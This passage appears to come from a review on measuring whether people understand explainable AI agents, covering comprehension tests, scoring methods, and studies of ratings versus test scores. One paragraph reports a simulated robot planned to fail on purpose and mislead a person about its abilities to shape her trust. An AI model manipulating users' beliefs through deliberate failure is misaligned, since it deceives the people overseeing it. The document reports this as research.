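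Among 201 people who did the task online, those whose robot started with the bottles intervened 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can than the other group, but average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so a robot that succeeded with the glass at the start gained enough trust to offset the extra interventions.

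The robot in this experiment never dropped anything, so every intervention was unnecessary and a rise in compliance was always an improvement. For a robot that makes mistakes, the same rise could mean people are following more of its bad advice.

### Separating good advice from bad

A person can even understand a system well and never follow it. One of the music systems that Cheung and colleagues tested was right only 20% of the time about whether a listener would like a song. A listener who realised this could expect the opposite of each prediction and be right 80% of the time, with zero compliance. The listeners trusted this system less than the two more accurate ones. According to a simulation of how they learned, they also came to expect more from the songs it predicted they would dislike.

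When each choice has only two options, compliance and the share of correct decisions are enough to work out how people treated good and bad advice. Let e be the agent's error rate, c compliance and k the share of correct decisions. Let G be the share of all choices in which a person followed good advice, and B the share in which she overrode bad advice. She complies when she follows good advice or fails to override bad advice, and she is correct when she follows good advice or overrides bad advice:

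c = G + (e − B)

k = G + B

Adding the two equations and solving for G, then subtracting them and solving for B, gives

G = (k + c − e) / 2

B = (k − c + e) / 2

Dividing G by 1 − e gives the proportion of good advice that people followed, and dividing B by e gives the proportion of bad advice that they overrode. (With three or more options the equations would fail, because someone who rejects bad advice might still choose wrongly.)

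Applied to the 2016 averages for the robot with the broken camera, with an error rate of 16.7%, the formulas give these approximate results:

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Bad advice overridden | 43% | 41% | 65% | 72% |

Compliance rose from 74% to 85% with confidence statements, but compliance alone doesn't show how much better people became at rejecting bad advice. Always following the advice would have been right 83% of the time, and only the three-sensor and confidence groups did better than that.

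This table is a reconstruction from averages, and Wang and colleagues did not publish these figures. The formulas work for a group's averages only if everyone in it faced the same error rate. A participant who died had to search the town again, which changed the number of choices she made and possibly the share that came with bad advice. The error rate is also uncertain, because Gurney and colleagues describe the same robot as wrong 20% of the time. The pattern is much the same at that rate. People without explanations would have followed about 79% of good advice and overridden 44% of bad, while those with confidence statements would have followed 98% and overridden about 68%.

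Even without explanations, people overrode bad advice about twice as often as good advice (43% against 22%). They could have done this without any idea of when the robot was wrong, by obeying its warnings and sometimes ignoring its assurances that a building was safe. The robot's only mistakes were false assurances, so its warnings were always right. Suppose that half of its correct recommendations were warnings (the actual share may differ). A teammate who obeyed every warning, and put on her gear at random in 43% of the buildings that the robot called safe, would override 43% of the bad advice and 21.5% of the good.

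### Good decisions without a diagnosis

Random caution can't explain why people who were given the robot's confidence statements did so well, but they might have simply overridden the robot whenever its confidence was below 75%.

A teammate would need to know little to use this rule in the earlier example of the café and the dead camera. The robot declares the café safe with 54% confidence if the microphone picks up hostile talk, and with 98% confidence if it picks up nothing.

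One teammate might hear only the confidence level and put on her gear whenever it is below 75%. Another might hear the sensor readings, work out that the camera is dead, and rely on the microphone. Both would put on the gear when the microphone picks up hostile talk and go in without it when the microphone is silent.

In this example, half of all buildings are dangerous. The microphone detects 80% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. Both teammates make the right choice in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 85%, of buildings. They override 80% of the robot's bad advice and follow 90% of the good. Always following its advice would be right only half the time, because the robot reports every building as safe. The two teammates' mission logs are identical, although only one teammate knows that the camera is broken.

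The two teammates would act differently if the penalty for dying were large enough. When the microphone is silent, the true chance of danger is 18%, but the robot estimates 2%. If putting on the gear takes one minute and the penalty for dying is five minutes, going in unprotected loses only 0.9 minutes on average, so the teammate who knows about the camera should leave the gear off. If the penalty is ten minutes, the average loss is 1.8 minutes and she should wear it. The teammate who relies on the 75% rule will go in unprotected either way, because the robot is still 98% confident that there is no danger.

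So behaviour can reveal understanding if researchers choose a situation in which knowledge of the fault and a rule of thumb lead to different actions. The choice that Wang and colleagues proposed, between body armour and a chemical suit, would work similarly. A log of ordinary missions may contain no such situation.

People can even make the right decision because they have misunderstood the robot. Chen and colleagues used their model to plan the actions of a table-clearing robot that would drop the wine glass nine times out of ten. The robot first reached for the can to see whether the person would intervene. If the person didn't, the robot inferred that they trusted it too much, and deliberately failed to pick up the bottles so that the person would be more likely to stop it when it reached for the glass.

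In simulation, this plan scored better on average than one that tried to raise trust as far as possible (−1.36 against −1.65). If it worked on a real person, she would be right to save the glass, but she would do so partly because the robot had led her to believe that it couldn't handle a plastic bottle. Her decision would improve even though her mental model had become less accurate. The simulation had no participants, so the study doesn't show that people would respond as the model predicts.

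### When more understanding doesn't mean better work

An explanation can also do the opposite, helping people understand an agent but slowing them down. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues studied this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021), using the computer game Minecraft. A person and a software teammate worked together on a house. The teammate could collect materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build.

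The teammate chose its actions with a small decision tree and used another to infer what the human was doing. The researchers compared three levels of explanation: none, a short phrase giving each tree's result, and the trees themselves, with the branches that led to the current decision highlighted. Every participant saw all three in random order and could also see the game from the teammate's point of view.

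In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play with each level of explanation. Every two minutes, the researchers hid the game and asked multiple-choice questions about three levels of what they call situation awareness. Some questions were about what was happening at that moment. Others were about how the teammate made decisions, such as which features of the game it considered. The rest were about what it would do next or what would have to change for it to do something else.

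The explanations made no significant difference to how well participants knew what was happening, probably because participants could see both players' screens. Both the phrases and the trees improved answers about how the teammate made decisions. Only the trees significantly improved predictions compared with no explanation. By this test, the trees gave participants the most complete understanding.

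In the second experiment, Paleja and colleagues timed 30 people as each built the house three times with the teammate, once with each level of explanation. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, but when they first built the house alone, their times fell into two clusters. The researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

Novices finished significantly sooner with the short phrases than with either the trees or no explanation. They were not significantly faster with the trees than with no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when they saw both how the teammate chose its actions and how it inferred theirs than when they saw only how it chose its actions.

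Paleja and colleagues think that reading the trees took up too much of the novices' attention. Experts may have known the game well enough to anticipate a cooperative teammate without help, and the explanations may only have distracted them. Both accounts are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them directly. The groups were small, and the researchers divided the players into experts and novices only after seeing their times.

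The players' ratings were more favourable to the explanations than their building times were. When the teammate showed its trees, players rated it as more intelligent, felt closer to it and thought they worked better with it than when it explained nothing. The researchers combined the ratings of experts and novices because they found the two groups' ratings similar, even though explanations had slowed the experts down. Trust rose significantly with the trees only among players who did not see the teammate's inferences about them.

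Building time would thus be a misleading measure of how the explanations affected understanding. Novices built faster with the short phrases than with the trees, and experts built fastest with no explanation, but participants answered the questions best when they had the trees.

The two experiments measured understanding and speed separately, because stopping players to ask questions could have disrupted their work. As a result, they can't show whether the players who understood the teammate best also built fastest with it. To find out, the researchers would have needed to test the builders' understanding too, perhaps after they finished the house.

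## Tests of comprehension that do not rely on ratings

The multiple-choice questions in the Minecraft study are one of many ways to test comprehension. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) collect others, for agents that learn by trial and error, in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They complain that researchers in this field often evaluate explanations without involving anyone who might use them. Those who do involve people tend to collect ratings, which reveal users' opinions but not what the explanations help them do. Gyevnar and Towers illustrate their tests with a small invented game but report no experiment, so the paper doesn't show how well each test works.

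### Two meanings of "objective"

Gyevnar and Towers call a measure objective if it records what people do, such as whether they correctly predict an agent's next move. Other researchers use the word for measures that involve no people. Xiong, Hu and colleagues built *XRL-Bench*, a benchmark for explanations that rank the parts of a state by their importance to the agent's decision. It measures fidelity by blanking out the parts that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the agent still chooses the same action. If the reconnaissance robot gives the same warning without the microphone reading, an explanation that named the microphone as the main reason is probably wrong. The benchmark also measures stability, which is low if a tiny change in the state produces a very different explanation.

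Xiong and colleagues class users' predictions of an agent's decisions as subjective, as do Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They do so because the results depend on who takes the test. This dependence is a good reason to choose participants carefully, but a prediction still has a right answer, whether or not the participant likes the explanation. Computed measures don't take account of who receives the explanation. An explanation could have perfect fidelity and stability yet consist of formulas that the robot's teammate can't read. Qing and colleagues concede that measuring without human feedback may be imprecise.

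The systematic review *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* notes that some researchers also call compliance an objective measure of trust. A reader told that an explanation did well on "objective metrics" therefore has to check whether participants answered any questions about the agent.

A question with a right answer can still test what people know about the explanation rather than about the agent, a distinction that *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also draws. Researchers should therefore take the correct answers from the agent itself, not from a decision tree that imitates it.

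### Predicting what an agent will do

In Gyevnar and Towers's game, a learned agent controls a soldier who protects villagers from skeletons. Several of their tests are for developers debugging an agent, either to check it before release or to find out why it went wrong.

The simplest test is to show someone a state and an explanation, and ask which action the agent will take. A high score shows that the person can follow the agent's policy in the states tested. However, some correct answers may be guesses. If the agent is a soldier that can attack or move in one of four directions, someone who guesses will be right 20% of the time, and more often if some of the moves are obviously bad. An agent may also take thousands of actions, so a person could predict many of them without understanding their purpose. Researchers can make the test harder by asking for the next several actions, or for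 the one the agent considers worst. They can't use a prediction test with explanations that state the next action, because participants could copy the answer.

Participants might also answer by remembering examples from their training. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) guarded against this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, which studied an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. They first checked that their 120 participants could recognise the agent's actions. Then, in four of the prediction questions, the agent's behaviour followed a chain of causes that participants had seen in training, but with different values.

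Researchers can test whether people know an agent's overall goal by training several agents with different reward functions and asking which goal a particular agent has. The soldier's goal might be to protect the villager, to kill only skeletons, or to die as soon as possible. A high score shows that a person can identify the agent's goal, and that knowledge should still apply when the map changes. But most people would guess that a soldier protects villagers, so testing only a soldier with that goal would reveal little. Including soldiers with less predictable goals makes the test more informative, but researchers have to train those agents too. As before, and for the same reason, the explanation can't describe the goal in full.

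Sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge, lie between a single move and the final goal. Someone who can predict them understands the agent's plan for the next few moves, which is often what a developer needs to know. But there is no agreed way to identify an agent's true sub-goal. Researchers have to label states with sub-goals by hand, so a high score may show only that participants interpret the agent's behaviour as the researchers do.

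Counterfactual questions are about what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Formally, a participant looks for a state s′ in which π(s′) ≠ π(s), or in which π(s′) is a particular action. She can choose from a list of changes or edit the map herself. In one example, moving the villager three tiles closer to the soldier gives him time to attack the nearest skeleton. A high score shows that the person knows what the decision depends on, but if the explanation was counterfactual, it may already have contained the answer. Marking some answers can also take a lot of computing, because it requires finding the smallest change that works.

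Gyevnar and Towers also suggest timing the answers. If people answer equally well with two explanations but faster with one, that one is probably easier to use. However, response times are very noisy, and speed alone doesn't show whether someone understood at once or gave up.

### Measuring the team's work

When people and agents work together, the most practical measure is how much they achieve. Gyevnar and Towers cite a study in which people solved chess puzzles with explanations from a supporting agent. A high score shows that the team works well, but researchers can't treat it as evidence that the player understood the explanations, because a strong player may not need them.

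They also propose counting conflicts, such as when teammates get in each other's way, misinform each other or attempt the same job. A low count suggests that the teammates can anticipate each other. However, conflicts are hard to count because researchers have to define them for every task, and the count can be low even when the team works poorly. For example, if the soldier guarded a villager by standing beside him all day, they might never collide, but the villager would get little farming done.

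Task completion time is easy to record, and faster is better if the quality is the same. But people can be fastest with no explanation, as the Minecraft experts were.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that all of these tests include a group that receives no explanation. If that group also does well, the questions were too easy or people could answer them from general knowledge. Gyevnar and Towers also want researchers to keep collecting ratings, because users' opinions affect whether they adopt a system and ratings can be compared with test scores. A user with a strong but false belief about an agent may be worse off than one who received no explanation, and researchers can find such users only if they have both a rating and a score for each person.

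### Finding faults and describing the mechanism

Developers often want to know which part of an agent is broken, and the repair question that Wang and colleagues asked the military students tests whether a person can identify it. A correct diagnosis is strong evidence of understanding because the person has to connect the robot's mistakes to a cause. But a participant can guess from a short list of parts, and can infer from the question that something is broken. Researchers can reduce both problems by adding "nothing is broken" to the options and testing robots with different faults.

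*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) is best known for its rating scales, but it also reviews ways to draw out a person's mental model. In the glitch detector task, researchers plant errors in an explanation and ask people to find them. In the nearest-neighbour task, people choose the explanation or diagram closest to what they believe. People can also think aloud as they work, draw a diagram, or teach the system back to the researcher. These freer methods reveal misconceptions that nobody thought to include in a multiple-choice test, but transcribing and coding the answers takes a long time.

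A person may predict correctly for a bad reason, so Hoffman and colleagues advise researchers to ask for a confidence rating and a written justification with each prediction. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants predicted which way an agent would go and then wrote down why. *GANterfactual* had people predict how a program would classify chest X-rays, then asked them what they thought the program relied on when it predicted pneumonia.

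Researchers can score such answers by breaking them into single statements and comparing these with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues split an expert's account of a car's cruise control into six statements. If a participant writes four statements and three match the expert's, three quarters of what she wrote is right, but she has given only half of the expert's account. Researchers need to report both figures, because someone who writes a single correct statement would get 100% on the first.

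Hoffman and colleagues also recommend using more than one method, since different methods may give different results. They cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well with a limited or incorrect understanding of it. They suggest giving the slower tests to 10 or 12 representative participants. If participants with better mental models also perform better, later studies could measure performance alone.

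### Stopping the task to ask questions

People may forget or reinterpret what they knew during a mission by the time it ends. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed, avoids this by testing them partway through. Researchers interrupt a simulation with questions, as in the Minecraft study, and compare the answers with its true state at that moment. The three levels of question in that study correspond to perception, comprehension and projection in Endsley's model. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, reports that researchers in many fields treat this model as fundamental.

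*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) applies the same levels to what people know about an AI system. Researchers could stop the reconnaissance robot's mission outside a café and ask participants what the microphone reported, why the robot called the building dangerous, and what it would have said about the building if the microphone had detected nothing.

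The levels need separate scores, because someone can remember every sensor reading without knowing what the robot does with them. The test also depends on choosing the right questions. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* warns that earlier measures for drivers may lack construct validity, because researchers started from their own ideas of what drivers should be aware of.

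### What the agent values

A person teaching a robot her preferences needs to know what it has learned so far. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) propose four tests of whether people know an agent's reward function. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a teammate's health and the time taken.

In the free-response test, people describe which features matter to the robot and how they rank. Researchers turn the description into a set H, which contains the features and a ranking for each pair, and compare it with the robot's true set R:

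score = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

The score is the number of items the sets share, divided by the number of different items across both sets. Suppose the robot considers its teammate's health and the time, and gives health more weight. R then has three items: health, time, and "health above time". A participant who names both and ranks them correctly, but also includes battery life and ranks it last, adds three wrong items (battery life and its two rankings). This one wrong feature lowers her score from 1 to 3/6, or 0.5.

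Another test uses the same formula, but people choose the features from a list that includes decoys. This makes marking easier, though the list may alert people to features they hadn't noticed.

The other two tests are about behaviour. In one, people see several routes and choose the one the robot would consider best, and the score is the share they get right. In the other, they demonstrate the best route themselves. If R(ξ*) is the reward for the best possible route and R(ξᴴ) is the reward for the participant's route, the score is

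1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / R(ξ*)

which simplifies to R(ξᴴ)/R(ξ*). This works for positive rewards but fails when the rewards are costs, as they mostly are for the reconnaissance robot. If the best route costs 10 minutes and the participant's costs 20, the rewards are −10 and −20, so she scores 2, while a perfect route scores only 1. One solution is to measure her improvement over a poor route. If a random route costs 30 minutes, she has saved 10 of the 20 minutes she could have saved, for a score of 0.5.

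Sanneman and Shah separate knowledge of features from knowledge of behaviour, because someone might know what a robot values but be unable to predict what it will do. Their statistical analysis of how well people's goals matched an agent's reward function gives this division some support. It found two underlying factors, which they named feature alignment and policy alignment, according to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025). It is less clear that researchers should add all four scores together, as the 2021 paper proposes, because a participant who guesses between two routes averages 0.5 on that test, while one who knows nothing about the robot may score close to zero for their description.

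### Checking the tests on a real car

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence on whether these tests agree with one another. The researchers built a display that shows how strongly a car's planner responds to concepts such as "Approaching stopped vehicle". On a private track, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the display showed the planner responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. When the researchers took the cone away, the car braked in the same place, so they knew the answer to a counterfactual question, whether the car would brake without the cone.

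They then showed recordings of this and two other surprising events to nine drivers and engineers from the company and to 30 members of the public. Before and after seeing the display, participants chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, and explained their prediction in writing. In both groups, people who got better at choosing the reason also tended to get better at predicting. The written answers showed the same relation among the public, but it was less certain among the experts (p = .06).

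Kenny and colleagues conclude that prediction can be a reliable proxy for the quality of a person's mental model. Their evidence is encouraging but covers only three events. The display also nearly stated the right reason, so a participant who read "Approaching stopped vehicle" had little left to work out. The scores combined correctness with confidence, so someone who was already right and only became more confident in both answers counted as improving on both tasks.

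Their later SAGAT study, with 100 people and recordings from Las Vegas, used a stricter comparison because the control group also had something to read, a display of the car's motion. In surprising situations, the explanations helped most with questions about what information the planner had received and least with predictions. This suggests that an average score across the three levels would overstate how well people could predict the car's behavior.

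### A test for the reconnaissance robot

A test for the reconnaissance robot could have 12 four-option questions, three on each of four kinds of knowledge. The example below uses the error rates invented earlier (90% detection and 5% false alarms for the camera, 80% and 10% for the microphone). This time the robot starts from a 60% chance of gunmen, and it still declares whichever state is more likely. Its camera is dead, but the robot has not detected the failure.

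| Camera | Microphone | Robot's belief in danger | Robot's report | Single change that would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Silent | 3% | Safe, 97% confident | Either sensor |
| Nothing | Hostile talk | 56% | Dangerous, 56% confident | Microphone only |
| Gunmen | Silent | 86% | Dangerous, 86% confident | Camera only |
| Gunmen | Hostile talk | Over 99% | Dangerous, over 99% confident | Neither |

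Researchers give participants the sensor readings and ask whether the robot will declare the building safe or dangerous, and whether its confidence will be above or below 75%. The third row is the best one to ask about. With a dead camera, only the top two rows occur, so a participant may have noticed that the verdict always follows the microphone, and that rule gives the wrong verdict in the third row. The question has to be about what the robot will report, not what the participant expects to find inside, because someone who knows that the camera is dead would put the chance of gunmen in the top row at 25%.

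**Which reading would change the AI's decision?** The options are the camera only, the microphone only, either one, or neither. Each option is correct in one row of the table, so nobody can do well by always choosing the same answer.

A participant can be asked which gear to take when the camera, the microphone and a perfectly reliable chemical sensor all detect nothing and the robot declares the building safe. She can take body armour, a chemical suit, both or neither. Each takes a minute to put on, and she loses ten minutes if she meets a danger without the right one. If she accepts the robot's 3% chance of gunmen, going without armour loses her about 20 seconds on average, so she should take neither. If she knows about the camera, the chance is 25% and the average loss is two and a half minutes, so she should take the armour. Someone who is merely cautious will probably take both.

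Participants see a log of a robot's readings from ten buildings and what was really inside each one, then choose whether the camera, the microphone, the chemical sensor or none of them is faulty. The other two questions of this kind should show logs from different robots, one with a dead microphone and one with no fault, so that "the camera" isn't always the correct answer. These questions should come last because they reveal that a sensor may be broken, which could influence the choice of gear.

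### Scoring the answers

Someone who knows nothing about the robot will still get about three of the 12 questions right. To allow for this, researchers can use

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

where chance is the share of questions that a guesser would get right. A participant with 7 of 12 right has a raw score of 0.58. With four options, chance is 0.25, so her corrected score is (0.58 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.44. One way to read this is that she knew the answers to about 5.3 questions and guessed the other 6.7, getting a quarter of those right. A guesser averages zero and can score below it through bad luck.

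The correction doesn't remove the effect of luck. A guesser has about a 1.4% chance of getting 7 or more right, so this participant almost certainly knows something. With 5 right, her corrected score would be 0.22, but a guesser would do at least that well 16% of the time. Three questions on each kind of knowledge are also too few to show what a particular person knows, since more than half of all guessers would get at least one of the three diagnosis questions right.

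The correction can make a large difference. In the loan software study, the online lenders' raw score was 33%, but their corrected score was about 0.13.

Chance is harder to define when one answer is more common than the others. Suppose researchers ask only whether the robot will say "safe" or "dangerous", and it says "safe" 80% of the time. A participant who always answers "safe", without looking at any of the readings, is right 80% of the time. With two options, the usual value for chance is 0.5, which gives her a corrected score of 0.6. That is higher than the score of the participant who diagnosed some of the faults in the longer test.

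One solution is to set chance at 0.8, the score for always giving the most common answer, which makes her corrected score zero. Another is to score the "safe" and "dangerous" cases separately and average them. She gets 100% of one and 0% of the other, so her average is 50%, and with chance at 0.5 her corrected score is again zero. A second participant, who is right in 90% of the "safe" cases and 60% of the "dangerous" ones, has a raw score of 84%, barely better than always answering "safe", but her average is 75% and her corrected score is 0.5. The average is more useful because it gives proper weight to the warnings, which are rare but important. Researchers could also write a test with equal numbers of "safe" and "dangerous" cases.

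A comparison group that gets no explanations is still useful, because people's guesses are seldom random. They may know that cameras often fail, or that robots in experiments tend to make mistakes. If that group has a corrected score of 0.3, a score of 0.44 with explanations is an improvement of only 0.14.

### Comparing scores with perceived understanding

Suppose that the participant who scored 0.44 also rated herself 6 out of 7 on "I understand the robot's decision-making process". Her rating converts to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference between 0.83 and 0.44 doesn't measure overconfidence. A 6 doesn't mean that she expects to answer 83% of the questions correctly, and she may not have had these questions in mind.

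A fairer method is to ask for the rating before the test and then, before she sees her results, ask how many questions she thinks she got right. If she says ten and the answer is seven, she has overestimated herself by three. Researchers can also collect a confidence level for each answer:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers correct

If a participant's confidence averages 80% and 58% of her answers are right, she is overconfident by 22 percentage points. Researchers should calculate this difference from the raw score rather than the score corrected for guessing. Someone who knows she is guessing among four options should state 25% confidence, and she will be right about 25% of the time, so the raw score correctly shows no overconfidence.

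Some researchers merge confidence and correctness into one number. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* weighted people's predictions about a self-driving car by their confidence. Kenny and colleagues counted confidence as negative when the answer was wrong, so a person's score rose if they became less sure of a wrong answer. A driver who becomes less sure in this way has improved, because she may watch the road more carefully, but she still doesn't know why the car braked. A researcher who reports only the combined number can't distinguish her from someone who does.

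As with trust, researchers should compare people's ratings of their own understanding with their test scores among those who had the same robot and the same messages. If everyone overrates themselves by the same amount, the ratings still put people in the right order, and a designer could use them to find those who need more training. Ratings that are unrelated to the scores can't be used this way, even if the group's average is accurate.

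## Studies that measured both ratings and comprehension

Researchers who collect ratings and test scores in one experiment can see whether an explanation changes both. Among the military students, the robot's confidence statements raised the ratings but lowered the test scores. In experiments with other agents, sometimes both rose and sometimes only one did.

### Better predictions without more trust

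In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal and colleagues hypothesized that explanations based on cause and effect would help people understand a StarCraft II agent's strategy, and that better understanding would promote trust.

The explanations come from a graph of causes and effects in the game. For example, more barracks allow a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. The researchers drew the graph by hand, and a program estimated the strength of each effect from the agent's games. To explain why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks, the program compares the two chains of effects. In one example, the agent has one supply depot and would ideally have three, so the explanation is that the agent needs more depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

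The researchers divided 120 people evenly into four groups, which received short causal explanations, more detailed causal explanations, simpler explanations or none. The simpler explanations used a template from Khan and colleagues and named a variable that the action would probably increase. Participants watched five clips of the game and rated the explanations after each. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips and filled in a trust scale.

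People given the short causal explanations correctly predicted about 5.5 of the eight actions, significantly more than people given the simpler explanations (4.5) or none (4.2). They rated their own understanding only 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than those two groups did on a five-point scale, which was not a significant difference. Trust did not differ significantly either, whether the item asked about confidence in the agent or about its predictability, reliability or safety.

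The comprehension test detected an improvement that did not show up in the ratings, though the ratings may have risen by too little for the experiment to detect. Judging by the published p-values, perceived understanding could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 points lower to 1.0 point higher with the short causal explanations than with the simpler ones.

Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with an agent before they trust it, or that this agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If it played badly, people who understood it better had no reason to trust it more.

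The experiment also tested the second hypothesis only indirectly, by comparing average trust between groups. The researchers had a trust rating and a prediction score for each participant, but they did not report whether the two were correlated. They did check whether prediction scores were related to experience with StarCraft or to the number of questions participants had asked about the agent, and found no significant relation in either case.

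### The explanation people prefer and the one that helps

People may also give higher ratings to an explanation that helps them less. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, by Tambwekar and Gombolay, compared four ways of presenting one policy, a small decision tree that controlled a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each of 231 people saw the policy as a diagram of the tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a short computer program. All four versions represented the policy exactly and contained the same information.

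Participants watched four short clips of the car and chose its next few actions from five options. They then answered the same four questions with the explanation in front of them. People with the diagram got about 1.3 more questions right than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the plain text, after adjustment for their first answers.

Participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the diagram, although the diagram was better on the only performance measure in the experiment. One of the usefulness items was "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance".

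Tambwekar and Gombolay describe this as a trade-off between preference and performance. That is fair for the simplified text, but the evidence is limited because they report no significant difference in ease of use between the diagram and either text, or in trust between any of the formats. The questionnaire also had no item about understanding, so the experiment can't show whether people felt they understood the car better when they read about it.

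Ratings and performance also differed for the program. People found it harder to use than any other format, and one participant called it "functionally useless" for the task. But on a score that combined correctness with confidence, people improved significantly more with the program than with the simplified text.

The diagram's advantage over the simplified text also increased with participants' computing experience, so designers have less reason to choose the diagram if their users have no such experience. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported having any.

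The ratings also depended on an opening video that was unrelated to the explanations. Some participants watched the car reach a finish line and others watched it crash, although the same policy controlled the car in both videos. Those who saw it succeed had a significantly better attitude to it afterwards, but they were no better at predicting what it would do.

A researcher who relied on ratings would have chosen the wrong explanation for both the highway car and the military students' robot. The robot's confidence statements left out the information the students needed. The simplified text contained the car's whole policy, but people still made less use of it than of the diagram. This may be because readers can follow one path through a tree diagram and ignore the rest, but have to search a text for the rules that apply.

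### Higher ratings without higher scores

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared more kinds of explanation than any of the other experiments. In their task, which involved no sequence of decisions, 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about short stories with suggestions from a virtual assistant. One group saw only the suggestions. Seven other groups each also saw one kind of explanation, such as a decision tree, similar past cases, or a counterfactual, which described how the story would have to change for a different answer to be the most likely.

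Afterwards, participants filled in a trust scale and a 30-item survey of what the researchers call explainability. Many of the survey's items, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning," measure perceived understanding.

| | Explainability (30–210) | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Importance of each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
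| Share of experts choosing each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| No explanation | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

People rated the counterfactual explanations significantly more explainable than no explanation, but did not answer significantly more questions correctly with them. No kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, trust or compliance.

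The group without explanations gave an average rating of about 5.3 out of 7 per item, even though the assistant had given them no reasoning to understand. Wording also affected ratings. People rated a sentence about the share of experts who chose each answer significantly higher than a table of probabilities, although both give a percentage for every option.

The main weakness of this comparison is that it scored how well participants answered questions with the assistant's help, not how well they understood how the assistant worked. There was no real assistant to understand, because the researchers wrote all the suggestions and explanations themselves and told participants that a different assistant was helping with each question. The experiment shows that ratings of explanations can rise while decisions stay the same, but it can't show what would have happened to comprehension.

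In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues checked whether people had understood the explanations. Ten graduate students in computer science, none with much experience of reinforcement learning, asked a simulated taxi why it had made a move, why it had not made a different one, and when it would make a particular move. Each student used two interfaces, one with visual explanations and one with text explanations that the researchers generated by adapting Hayes and Shah's method.

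According to the test statistic, the lowest understandability rating for the visual explanations was higher than the highest for the text explanations. Trust ratings were almost as far apart. But students correctly told the researcher what the explanation meant in every trial they completed, with either interface.

Students gave up on several of the text explanations because they found them too hard to read, and the comprehension scores left out these failures. If Mishra and colleagues had counted those trials as wrong, the visual explanations would have scored higher on comprehension as well as in the ratings. The students' low ratings of the text were therefore probably justified. The test also covered only the explanations, not what the taxi would do on another trip.

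### Ratings and scores that rise together

The clearest improvement in both ratings and comprehension comes from one of two experiments in Boggess, Kraus and Feng's *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). They studied teams in which each robot follows its own policy and sees only the nearby part of the map. In a search-and-rescue mission, the robots may finish some tasks in a different order each time, so an explanation has to distinguish what must happen from what may happen. In one example, two robots can complete task C only after task A, and task B "may need to be completed" as well.

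The researchers compared these explanations with those from a method designed for single agents, which they applied to each robot separately before merging the results. Its explanations include only conditions treated as certain. All 21 participants used both kinds of explanation and answered six questions with each. With the new explanations, they correctly answered significantly more questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. They also rated the new explanations significantly higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust.

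The other experiment tested summaries of a whole mission with 20 people. On average, they answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the older kind, a large and significant difference. But of the seven ratings, only the one for completeness was significantly higher. So the same researchers, using the same scales and similar participants, found that ratings changed with comprehension in one experiment but barely changed in the other.

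Before rating the summaries, participants learned how many questions they had answered correctly, and they earned a bonus for correct answers. On most scales, they didn't favour the summaries that had just earned them money. This makes it a little less likely that good results alone produced the higher ratings in the experiment with 21 people. It doesn't rule that out, because the score differences in that experiment were two to three times as large relative to their spread.

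Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the older summaries because they looked like familiar flowcharts. Neither experiment had a condition without explanations, so the results show only that the new explanations were better than the alternative.

*Mental Model Alignment* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker evidence. It tested explanations of agents that play Atari games, using behaviour trees, which break a task into a main plan with sub-goals and a backup plan in case the main plan fails. Ten people answered 85% of questions correctly with the new trees and rated their mental effort at 40, where lower is better. The corresponding figures were 75% and 45 with an earlier kind of behaviour tree, 70% and 50 with decision trees, and 65% and 60 with a policy that had no tree.

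Those averages are strongly correlated across the four methods, at −.94, but Wan and colleagues do not report how much individuals varied or any significance tests. They also claim that their approach increases trust, although they report no trust ratings.

### When two tests of understanding disagree

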